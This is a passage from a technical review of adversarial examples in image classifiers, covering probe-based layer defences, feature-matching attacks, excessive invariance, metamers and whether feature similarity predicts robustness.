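Like a final linear layer, a linear probe comparing two classes responds only to the part of a feature change that lies along the difference between their weight vectors. An attacker who targets the network's output chooses a change that reduces the original class's lead over the other class, as computed by the layers after the probe. The probe may not respond to the direction that reduces this lead fastest.

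Suppose again that a layer has two features and the tail classifies by the sign of the second. Natural inputs of class "positive" have features near (10, 0.5), and those of class "negative" have features near (−10, −0.5), so a probe can separate the classes perfectly using only the first feature. An attack that moves (10, 0.5) to (10, −0.5) flips the output but not the probe's prediction, because the probe still decodes the original class from the first feature, which the tail ignores.

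Error amplification explains why this happens so often in the early and middle layers. The disturbance there is still small compared with the features, so the output of a linear probe trained on natural images barely changes. Later layers amplify the part of the disturbance that affects the network's output, and near the end it is large enough to change the probe's prediction as well. On this account, Liao and colleagues and Fort and Lakshminarayanan observed the same process with different methods.

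The probe results are evidence against one version of premise 2. If "similar features" means that a probe assigns both inputs to the same class, then similar features at a middle layer do not secure the same output. Most of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's adversarial images met this condition at most layers, but the network still misclassified them.

The results also don't show that the middle layers are robust, because direct attacks at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of every reported probe to zero. The probes had survived the earlier attacks because those attacks targeted the output. The direct attacks also produced the opposite case, where the reading at an early layer was completely wrong but the later layers still mostly recovered the right class.

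This makes it hard to say which layer causes a misclassification. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, discuss an existing method that scores a feature extractor by how far two inputs must move before their features become identical. This method counts an extractor that never gives two inputs the same features as perfectly robust, because a suitable later layer could in principle undo any bad choice of features. The middle layers of image classifiers usually hold far more numbers than the image, so the method attributes none of the error to them. Wang and Cullina get informative scores by first projecting the features at random onto a smaller space. Their point also applies to probes, because the actual tail may fail to recover the right class even when some other later layer could.

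### A defence that combines the layers' votes

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used their finding to build a defence. If an attack on the output leaves the probes' predictions at most layers intact, a network that combines those predictions should be harder to fool. They combined the probes' logits with a rule called CrossMax, because simple averaging would let an attacker succeed by pushing one layer's score very high. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across layers from all of that class's scores. The final score for each class is its third-highest across the layers, so extreme scores from one or two layers are not enough to make a class win.

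They also gave the network four copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast. They tested a combination of three such networks, without adversarial training, against a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences at 8/255. They reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 result would have beaten the best defence on the RobustBench leaderboard by about 5 points.

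Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues re-evaluated the defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) and corrected their results in 2025. They trained it with the published code and got 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The larger models behind the 72% figure were not public. They then attacked 100 test images from each dataset with methods adapted to the defence.

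| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD against averaged votes, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this and a second adapted attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

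The high AutoAttack scores came largely from gradient masking. The random changes to the input made the loss surface so jagged that following its slope didn't help the attack, and CrossMax made this problem worse. Zhang and colleagues bypassed CrossMax by replacing it with a plain average, attacking the easier network, and then testing the resulting images on the real defence. They dealt with the randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws, and both techniques were already standard. They also tested the original evaluation code on a modified network that was certain to have an adversarial input near every image, and the code found one only 60% of the time.

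The drop from 62% to 11% limits what the probes can show. CrossMax requires an attacker to shift the scores of several layers at once, and on most images a change of 8/255 was enough to do so. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had shown that an attack on one layer usually does not fool distant layers. That result doesn't rule out a small change that fools them together, and an attacker who knows about the vote will look for one.

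Before it was corrected, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) reported robust accuracies of only 3.5% and 0.3%. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced these figures to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit of 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original image, so the total could reach 160/255, a change anyone can see. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the figures in the table come from attacks that stay within the limit.

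Fort also reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers. This is higher than 14% but less than half of the original claim. He adds that some successful attacks on this version change what people see. When he showed a lecture audience altered images of a house and the sea with a short list of possible classes, they mostly chose "road" and "mountain", as the network had. If this were common, premise 4 would be harder to apply because the correct class would no longer be obvious. But two images are weak evidence, and when Zhang and colleagues inspected their own adversarial images, only some had changes that a person could interpret.

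### Layerwise feature paths

In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) returned to the idea that the layers of an ordinary network hold usable evidence of an attacked image's original class. For each class and each block of layers, they averaged the features of the training images to get a class centre. A class's path is the sequence of its centres through the network. They then computed the cosine similarity between a test image's features and each class centre at each block.

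A natural image typically stays close to the path of its own class, and gets closer with depth. An adversarial image starts near its original class and moves towards the wrong one, so it does not fit any single path well. Sun and colleagues flagged an image as adversarial if its combined similarity to every class fell below a threshold, which caught 80.3% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images in a ResNet-20. Images that passed kept the network's ordinary classification. For flagged images, blocks 2, 3 and 4 each voted for the class with the nearest centre.

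In a standard ResNet-18, this method raised accuracy on adversarial images from 4.9% to 46.1%, compared with 50.7% for an adversarially trained network. Accuracy on natural images fell from 92.2% to 80.0%, slightly above the adversarially trained network's 78.5%. The method needs no adversarial training, though Sun and colleagues used adversarial images to set the threshold and choose which blocks vote.

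The 46.1% was measured under an attack that maximised the ordinary classifier's loss, with no term for the paths. It therefore confirms, through a different way of reading the features, that such an attack leaves traces of the original class in the middle of the network. It does not measure robust accuracy against an attacker who knows about the defence, who could add similarity to the class centres to the loss and try to move the whole path towards the wrong class. Sun and colleagues do not report such an attack, and the defence based on layer votes lost most of its apparent robustness once Zhang and colleagues adapted their attack to it.

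## Different images with matching features

An attack on a network's output usually leaves the original class readable in the middle layers. An attacker can also target the features directly, as in the earlier example of a cat altered to have a dog's features. The network then gives the cat and dog pictures the same class, which is wrong for the cat. A network can make a similar error without a feature attack when it ignores changes that turn one thing into another.

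### Copying another image's features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, begin with two unrelated photographs, a source x and a guide v. They look for an altered source x′ that solves

minimise ‖h(x′) − h(v)‖², with every pixel value of x′ within δ of its value in x

The objective has no term for class. They usually set δ to 10 on the 0–255 scale, slightly above the common limit of 8, and could see no trace of the guide in the altered pictures.

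Most of their experiments used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They tried layers from the second convolution (Conv2) to FC7, the last layer before the class scores. They measured success by dividing the altered image's distance from the guide by the source's distance from the guide, so 1 means no progress and 0 means a perfect match. The table gives the averages.

| Largest pixel change (of 255) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
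|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| FC7 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

An almost invisible change to one photograph removed 88% of the distance between its FC7 features and those of an unrelated photograph, the guide. The altered image's features were often closer to the guide's than those of any other image in the guide's class. Early layers were harder to match, which fits the earlier finding that small differences grow with depth.

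The altered images were usually classified like the guide images whose features they matched. With FC7 as the target layer and δ = 10, CaffeNet assigned 95 of 100 altered images to the guide's class and none to the source's class. In the same test, other networks, including AlexNet and GoogLeNet, assigned 97% to 100% to the guide's class.

Sabour and colleagues also compared these images with ones made by attacking the output. At the fifth convolution, an output attack left 70% of the active units in common with the source, while a feature attack left 33%. An attacker can therefore disturb the middle layers much more than an output attack does.

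Training doesn't seem to cause this weakness. When Sabour and colleagues replaced CaffeNet's weights with random orthogonal ones, the ratio at FC7 was again 0.12 at δ = 10, so they suspect the architecture is responsible. For some low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters, the attack didn't work until they loosened the limit so far that traces of the guide became visible.

### Which image the features match

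These results support premises 1 and 2, but they test premise 2 only weakly, because there is no particular reason to expect the remaining difference to point towards a class boundary.

For premise 4, it matters which image supplies the features. If an altered car has a dog's features, agreement with the dog produces the wrong answer. A feature penalty instead compares the altered car with the original car. If that comparison succeeds, it also blocks the attack, because distances obey the triangle inequality:

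‖h(x′) − h(v)‖ ≥ ‖h(x) − h(v)‖ − ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

Let D be the distance between the source's features and the guide's. For the altered image's features to be within 0.12D of the guide's, they must be at least 0.88D from the source's. If no allowed pixel change can move the features more than 0.3D from the source's, they stay at least 0.7D from the guide's. Premise 4 then depends on whether the network classifies the original car correctly.

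Adversarial training appears to provide some of this protection without an explicit feature penalty. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, repeated the matching experiment on the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 networks. With ordinary training, they could consistently get close to the target's features while staying near the source image, but with adversarial training they needed pixel changes much larger than those used in training. When they removed the limit on pixel changes for the adversarially trained networks, the resulting image looked like the target. A failed gradient search doesn't prove that no match exists within the smaller limits.

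### Transfer to a second network

The premises apply to one network at a time. Two images with matching features in one network may not have matching features in another. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually did not assign them to the guide image's class.

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, designed their "activation attack" for this situation. The attacker has full access to one network and takes ten gradient steps to reduce the Euclidean distance between the source and target images' features at a chosen layer. The attacker then shows the altered image to a second network. The table gives results for attacks made on a DenseNet-121 and tested on a ResNet-50, with a pixel limit of 0.07 (about 18/255), and compares the activation attack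 with the best of three attacks that used the classification loss.

| Dataset and attack | Misclassified | Classified as the target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, activation attack | 91.5% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-10, best output attack | 84.1% | 42.5% |
| ImageNet, activation attack | 80.6% | 2.6% |
| ImageNet, best output attack | 47.8% | 2.3% |

On CIFAR-10, copying features in one network often copied the classification in the other, which suggests that the two had learned similar features. On ImageNet, the attack usually changed the classification, but rarely to the target class. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to less similar class regions in the two ImageNet networks, which were also less accurate. The attack's success also depended on the layer. The best layers for CIFAR-10 had well-separated classes and were deep in the DenseNet but in the middle of VGG19, another image classifier.

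Attackers still use this approach. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports feature-matching attacks that transfer to commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes an attack that matches the features of image patches as well as those of the whole image.

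### Networks that ignore real changes

Feature attacks exploit a network that is too sensitive to small pixel changes. A network with the opposite fault, excessive invariance, fails to respond when the correct class changes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) define an invariance-based adversarial example as an input x* that has the same features, logits or classification as another input x but a different correct class.

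To find such inputs, they built an image classifier in which every step is reversible, so it loses no information. Its final vector has as many numbers as the image. The first 1,000 are the logits for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the logits of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first, and therefore the same 1,000 class probabilities. Premises 1 and 2 held perfectly, while premise 4 failed.

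Poor classification was not the cause, since the network had an ImageNet error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18. Nor was reversibility, since a gradient search found similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152, with approximately equal logits.

On MNIST, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on the ignored numbers alone, and its error rate was 0.34%, slightly below the logits' 0.39%. The ignored numbers held enough evidence to identify the digit, but the network's classification did not depend on them. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which does not train a network to use further evidence once it predicts the training labels well.

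Their remedy is a new loss that trains the second classifier to predict the class from the ignored numbers and trains the network to prevent this. The second classifier's error rose to 27.7%, while the error of the logits stayed at 0.38%. Swapping the ignored numbers between images then changed a digit's style but not its identity. They also tested the method on digits with an added pixel whose position indicated the class. When they removed that pixel at test time, the network's error was 57.1% with ordinary training and 34.7% with the new loss, so the new loss reduced the network's reliance on the pixel but did not eliminate it.

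A simpler case shows how robustness and excessive invariance can have the same source. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or white. This step removes most small changes, which makes the classifier very robust. But it can also make a picture of a 1 and a picture of a 4 identical, and then no later layer can tell them apart.

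The same thing can happen in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and usually shrink an image before processing it. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) constructed pairs of images that have opposite correct answers to the same question but become identical when the model resizes them. The model's average accuracy on a pair is therefore exactly one half, however long it reasons. Their method could produce such pairs for 17 of the 20 image-processing configurations they examined. Because these pairs were constructed, they don't show how often ordinary errors have this cause.

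### A certificate for the wrong class

Jacobsen and colleagues did not limit how much an image could be changed in their 2018 experiments. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) added a limit in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, because without one any naturally misclassified digit would count as a successful attack. They asked whether a small change could alter an image's correct class while a robust network's classification stayed the same.

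For each of 100 MNIST digits, an automated search found the most similar training image of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.4, the automated search succeeded on 37% of digits and the manual edits on 88%.

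Tramèr and colleagues tested a published classifier on these images. For at least 87% of the original test digits, the classifier is proven to give the correct label and to keep it under any change of up to 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the 100 automated examples, but its labels matched the human labels on only 63%. On the manual examples, its labels matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but the label it guaranteed was no longer correct for many of these images.

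More robust networks did worse on this test. On successful attacks with a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that limit never did. The set of images was small, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend across networks trained at a range of limits. Even networks trained at limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these larger changes than an undefended network.

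Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarial training made it harder to give one image the features of another. Their finding seems to conflict with that of Tramèr and colleagues, who studied final classifications within a fixed limit rather than features. But images with different features can still get the same class.

The MNIST limit of 0.4 is also unusually large, about 13 times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and they suspect that defences trained at 32/255 are already too invariant. Their results are therefore stronger evidence of a problem with large limits than with penalties trained at 8/255.

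### Model metamers

The images discussed so far come from searches designed to find failures. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked what an image with matching features looks like when the search does not favour a wrong class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until its features at one layer closely matched those of a natural image, and called the result a model metamer. In networks with connections that bypass layers, they matched features only at points where all branches meet.

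About 20 people per experiment sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so chance was about 6%. Metamers from the early layers of ten image classifiers were easy to recognise, but recognition fell with depth and was close to chance at the latest layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still gave each metamer the same class as the corresponding natural image. Networks trained without labels and speech-recognition networks had the same problem.

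Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50, so each network seems to be insensitive to some changes that affect others. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, finding that images that matched the late-layer features of several networks at once could look natural and recognisable, while those that matched a single network could not be recognised. The search method also affects the result. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search and found images that were further from the original than metamers, but that other networks recognised far more often. Metamers show that unrecognisable matches exist, but they may not be typical of images with matching features.

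Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, although those from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images. The amount of robustness mattered less than the training method. Across 25 adversarially trained image classifiers, Feather and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's robust accuracy and how recognisable its metamers were (0.31, not statistically significant). *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that don't alter a network's prediction, and treats as an open question whether robustness to small changes helps with these.

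### Agreement within a class and across classes

A network should give two images similar features when the difference between them doesn't affect the correct class, and different features when it does. Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different correct class. If the training limit ε is below ε*(x), no allowed change alters the correct class, so the network is right to keep its original answer. If ε is above ε*(x), some allowed changes do alter the correct class, and training for agreement teaches the network to misclassify the changed images.

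The value of ε*(x) differs between images, and no simple pixel distance captures it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance under which images of the same class are always closer together than images of different classes is as hard as the classification task. With such a distance, a program could classify any image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled image.

Even with a safe limit, a feature penalty rewards only agreement. A network that gives every input the same features has a feature divergence of zero and cannot tell classes apart. The classification loss prevents this extreme on the training images, but it does not directly stop the network from giving an image and a class-changing edit of it the same features when the training data lacks such edits.

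Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, measured this side effect on a task where the correct answer is always provable. The task is to find a graph's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all its points. Attaching a second graph by one link never changes which of the original links belong to the tree, but attaching it by two links can. Dong and Qin trained a transformer to ignore one-link attachments, using three methods. Its accuracy hardly changed, and the share of cases in which a harmless attachment altered its answer fell from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%. But among two-link attachments that did change the correct answer, the share it responded to fell from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%.

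The loss did not show up when Dong and Qin changed the answer by editing the cost of a link inside the original graph. The network still responded to these edits about 99.5% of the time, but it had become less responsive to attachments, the kind of change it had been trained to ignore. Running the ordinary network separately on each independent part of the graph avoided this trade-off, removing every observed error from harmless attachments while preserving both responses. Dong and Qin recommend testing invariance training with changes that resemble those used in training but provably alter the answer.

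## Whether feature similarity predicts robustness across trained networks

If feature agreement secures the classification, the networks whose features change least under attack should also keep the most accuracy. This prediction fits comparisons between ordinary and adversarially trained networks well, but it fits comparisons among adversarially trained networks less well, and one recent experiment appears to show the opposite.

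### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Cianfarani and colleagues compared natural and adversarial features using CKA and described them as indistinguishable by similarity measures in adversarially trained networks. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the CKA score fell to nearly zero by the last layer, and accuracy was 94.9% on natural inputs and zero on adversarial ones. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports the same difference between adversarially trained and ordinary networks when they are trained with contrastive losses.

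This mostly compares networks with no robustness to networks with some. It doesn't show that more similarity goes with more robustness among the networks that have some, and results from Cianfarani and colleagues point the other way. They adversarially trained networks of ten widths, where a wider network has more features per layer. Natural and adversarial features differed more in the wider networks, but robust accuracy was higher (48.9% in the widest network and 42.9% in the narrowest). Accuracy on natural images rose too, so the drop under attack hardly changed (38.7 points in the widest and 39.5 in the narrowest). They suggest that wider networks have spare capacity to represent the two kinds of input differently.

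Other networks were trained against different kinds of attack. Natural and adversarial features were highly similar for every kind except "Snow", which covers parts of the picture with artificial snowfall. Yet the network trained against Snow correctly classified 67.4% of images attacked with Snow, while the network trained against the usual pixel changes correctly classified 46.3% of images attacked with those changes. The two figures are not directly comparable because the attacks may differ in difficulty, but the Snow result does show that a network can lose relatively little accuracy under attack without highly similar features.

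A relation found on one dataset may also fail on another. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) studies a related question, whether robust networks have features similar to each other's. Similarity between networks rose with robustness on ImageNet, but networks trained on other datasets showed no clear trend when the inputs were ordinary images.

### Batches within one network

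Comparing batches of images inside a single network removes differences in training. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness*, did this for CIFAR-10 networks attacked with PGD at 8/255. For each batch they computed the cosine similarity between the features of every pair of natural images, which gives a square matrix M(X), and then did the same for the adversarial versions to get M(X′). The gap between the matrices is the average absolute difference of their entries:

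DS = (1/B²) Σᵢⱼ |Mᵢⱼ(X′) − Mᵢⱼ(X)|

where B is the number of images in the batch. They plotted DS against the number of correct answers that the batch lost under attack. The correlation was 0.491 for standard adversarial training. It was 0.366 for TRADES, which also penalises differences between the output probabilities for natural and adversarial images, and 0.428 for adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between their logits.

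Liu and colleagues call these correlations moderately strong. Squaring them shows that the matrix gap accounts for only 13% to 24% of the variation in lost accuracy. Each point in their plots is a batch, not a network, so a developer can't use these results to determine which of two networks is more robust.

DS also measures feature divergence only indirectly, because it compares images with each other and never compares an image with its own adversarial version. Suppose all cats have features (1, 0) and all dogs have (0, 1), and an attack gives each class the other's features. Every pair of images is as similar as before, so DS is zero, but the network misclassifies every image. CKA has a similar limitation.

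Feature similarity probably predicts robustness only loosely across networks, partly because the same feature distance has different consequences in different networks. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) examined how well the margin between logits tracks the input margin, which is the distance in pixel space to the decision boundary. Feature distance correlated with both margins. The rank correlation between the two margins was 0.72 in one adversarially trained network and 0.28 in another, although their robust accuracies were almost the same (40.2% and 41.4%). In the second network, the logit margin therefore predicts much less reliably how far an attacker has to move the image.

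### Agreement with the nearest neighbours

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* instead tests whether a network's predictions match its features. It compares a ResNet-18's prediction for each test image with the class of the training image that has the nearest features in the last layer before the logits. The accordance rate is the share of test images on which the two agree. The table gives this rate for CIFAR-10, beside accuracy under the same 20-step PGD attack. AdvCL is an earlier defence with a contrastive loss, and AFA is the method the paper proposes.

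| Training | Accordance, natural images | Accordance, attacked images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.54% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 76.56% | 67.95% | 49.18% |
| AdvCL | 84.46% | 76.16% | 53.93% |
| AFA | 95.34% | 84.43% | 57.77% |

The three defended networks are in the order that the intuition predicts, but the ordinary network has the highest accordance and gets every attacked image wrong. The attack moves an image's features among those of another class, and the final layer then classifies the image like others with similar features. This is good evidence for the part of premise 2 about the final layer, since inputs with similar features tend to get the same class. It doesn't show whether an attacked image's features stay near those of the original, and a defender needs them to.

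The order of the defended networks is not entirely stable either. On CIFAR-100, with a majority vote among the 100 nearest training images instead of the single nearest, AdvCL has higher accordance on attacked images than AFA (65.82% against 63.62%). But AFA is more accurate, slightly under PGD and by a wider margin under AutoAttack.

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* also compares total accuracies. In the adversarially trained network, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image gets 47.82% of attacked CIFAR-10 images right, close to the network's 49.18%. The paper takes such matches as evidence that misplaced features lead to the network's errors. But the accordance rate for the same method is 67.95%, so the two classifiers disagree on nearly a third of the images despite their similar accuracies.

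### An apparent reversal

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) conclude in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* that accuracy and feature stability can rank the same defences in opposite orders, which is the most direct challenge to the idea that feature similarity predicts robustness. They trained 48 small networks with two hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three had ordinary training. The other 45 were trained against adversarial attacks, with three random seeds for each combination of three attacks and five perturbation limits. The limits ranged from 2/255 to 32/255, with a separate scale for one of the attacks.

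The main measure is normalised displacement, the average distance between an image's natural and adversarial features divided by the median distance between the features of two natural images. A value of 0.2 means that the attack moves an image's features, on average, by a fifth of the typical distance between two digits. A second measure, neighbour recovery, is the share of attacked images whose own natural version is among the ten nearest natural images.

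All three attacks take one step along the gradient g of the loss and differ only in how they scale it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full limit ε. The attack that Ismalej and colleagues label ℓ₂ divides g by its Euclidean length. The one they label ℓ∞ divides g by its largest entry, so only the pixel with the steepest gradient moves by ε and the rest move less.

When each defence was scored against its own training attack, the networks trained on the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy. But their features moved the most, with the largest displacement of the defended groups (0.233 at the largest limit) and the lowest neighbour recovery (0.30).

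The comparison has two problems. First, the attacks differ greatly in strength. At 8/255, an undefended network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy to FGSM and only 5.5 to the ℓ∞ attack. At 32/255, the average Euclidean size of the change was 2.63 for FGSM and 0.64 for the ℓ∞ attack. The networks trained on the ℓ∞ attack were therefore tested against the weakest attack. Second, the accuracy figure comes from the ℓ∞ attack alone, while 0.233 and 0.30 are averages over all three attacks. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the displacement of these networks was 0.133, smaller than the 0.206 of the FGSM-trained networks under FGSM.

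The full results let readers compare every defence on the same attack. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost at the largest limit.

| Trained against | Lost to FGSM | Lost to ℓ₂ attack | Lost to ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 80.1 | 38.0 |
| FGSM | 32.6 | 47.0 | 10.2 |
| ℓ₂ attack | 41.2 | 39.8 | 13.9 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 | 66.6 | 17.3 |

The networks trained on the ℓ∞ attack are the weakest of the defended ones in every column, including the one for their own attack. The differences in that column are partly due to natural accuracy, since all three defended groups classified between 74% and 76% of the attacked digits correctly. Under FGSM, the networks rank in the same order by accuracy loss and by displacement. The FGSM-trained networks lost 32.6 points with a displacement of 0.206, the ℓ∞-trained networks lost 72.1 with 0.300, and the undefended networks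 lost 85.6 with 0.414. The ℓ₂-trained networks fall between the FGSM-trained and ℓ∞-trained networks on both measures. So the reversal disappears when all the networks are tested against the same strong attack.

The results from Ismalej and colleagues still support a narrower claim, that the two measures are not proportional. Training on the ℓ∞ attack reduced displacement under FGSM by 28% but reduced the loss of accuracy by only 16%. Training on FGSM reduced displacement by 50% and the loss by 62%. The margin guarantee gives a reason to expect this. A smaller displacement restores an image's correct classification only if it leaves the features on the correct side of the boundary, so the first reductions may correct few images and later ones many.

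The experiment is a weak basis for general conclusions in either direction. The networks are tiny, the attacks take a single step, and Ismalej and colleagues computed the figures above after compressing the 64 features to three dimensions with M-PHATE, a method designed for visualisation. For undefended networks under FGSM at 16/255, this compression lowered neighbour recovery from 0.87 to 0.25. In the original 64 dimensions, then, 87% of the attacked digits still had their natural version among their ten nearest neighbours out of 1,000, yet accuracy had fallen from 89.3% to 29.6%. An attacked image's features can therefore stay close to those of its natural version, by this standard, while the network misclassifies it.

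### Smaller feature changes that do more damage

An attack on intermediate layers separates the size of a feature change from its effect. *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) freezes a defended network and trains a linear probe on each block of layers. It then searches for an image that raises a weighted mixture of the network's own loss and the loss of one probe, usually the one on the second-to-last block. Once the probe misclassifies the image, the attack drops the probe's loss and uses only the network's. It succeeds only if the original network misclassifies the image.

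Yu and colleagues tested 20 published CIFAR-10 defences, and each was less accurate under LAFEAT than under AutoAttack. The table shows a selection.

| Defence | Accuracy first reported | Under AutoAttack | Under LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.04% | 60.04% | 59.94% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 52.94% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 35.94% |
| Stylized adversarial defense | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.09% |
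| Manifold regularization | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.21% |

LAFEAT's gain over AutoAttack is small, often 0.1 or 0.2 points, and the worst failures in the table were already visible without it. Some of the gain comes from a better loss function and step schedule rather than from the probes. Still, Yu and colleagues found that in several defended networks, attacking only an early block's probe often made the final output wrong. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this much less in their undefended network, where later layers mostly recovered the right class.

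In *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why LAFEAT works on adversarially trained networks. They used class centres at each layer, as Sun and colleagues later did, and measured the share of test images that lie nearest to the centre of their own class, which they call the clustering accuracy. On natural images, this share rises with depth until it roughly equals the network's accuracy, so in late layers the nearest class centre almost always matches the class the network assigns. They call this the clustering effect.

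The effect also holds when PGD attacks the output, but not under LAFEAT. In a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, LAFEAT reduced accuracy to 37.05%, compared with 38.75% for PGD, but reduced clustering accuracy less. More images stayed nearest to the correct class centre than were classified correctly. LAFEAT also changed the features at the last convolutional layer less on average. TRADES networks showed the same pattern in the clustering, with accuracies of 42.02% and 44.88%.

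So within one network, the attack that moved the features less caused more errors. The difference in accuracy is small, but its direction shows that average feature divergence does not reliably rank attacks. Jin and colleagues attribute the result to blind spots in adversarial training. They show that PGD pushes the features of every layer roughly along the gradient of the classification loss, so training on PGD images covers only changes of that kind. A simpler explanation, compatible with theirs, is that LAFEAT's changes may point more directly at a class boundary and so cross it over a shorter distance.

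### Correlation and cause

Some correlation between feature divergence and errors is unavoidable. By premise 1, every successful attack must change the features at least a little. Near the output it must usually change them a lot, because the tail can't magnify a difference much there. Finding large divergence in the last layers after a successful attack therefore adds little to the fact that the attack worked.

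Adversarial training could also produce both similarity and accuracy without one causing the other. It trains the whole network to label attacked images correctly. Early layers can help by suppressing the attacker's changes, and the tail can help by being less sensitive to the changes that remain. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks differ in both parts, so comparing them doesn't separate the two effects. The retraining experiments of Bakiskan and colleagues come closer to separating them, and they found that robust accuracy depended heavily on the tail even when the early layers were the same.

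Correlations within a network, like those of Liu and colleagues, avoid this problem because the training is the same for every batch. But they have another common cause, which is how close the images lie to a class boundary. A batch with many images near a boundary may show both more feature disruption and more errors.

The better test is to change the similarity and measure the effect on robustness. Liu and colleagues added a penalty based on the matrix gap to standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18. The penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.77% to 47.55% when applied after the last of four blocks, but lowered it slightly when applied after the first, second or third block (to 45.91%, 46.52% and 46.36%). *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* also reports that increasing the similarity of natural and adversarial features improved robustness,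 especially near the end of the network.

Two other interventions had mixed results. Yu and colleagues trained the intermediate probes adversarially along with the output, and accuracy under LAFEAT rose only from 41.05% to 41.26%. Jin and colleagues pulled features towards their class centres, and a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 38.02% to 42.52%. In a larger network, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 44.24% to 44.10%, although accuracy under LAFEAT rose by 2 points. They also changed the attack used in training, so the gains can't be credited to the tighter clusters alone.

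Matching features late in the network gives the clearest benefits, but that is also where a penalty on features is most similar to a penalty on the outputs. These gains are therefore weak evidence that feature agreement in the middle of a network makes it more robust.

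## How training penalises feature divergence

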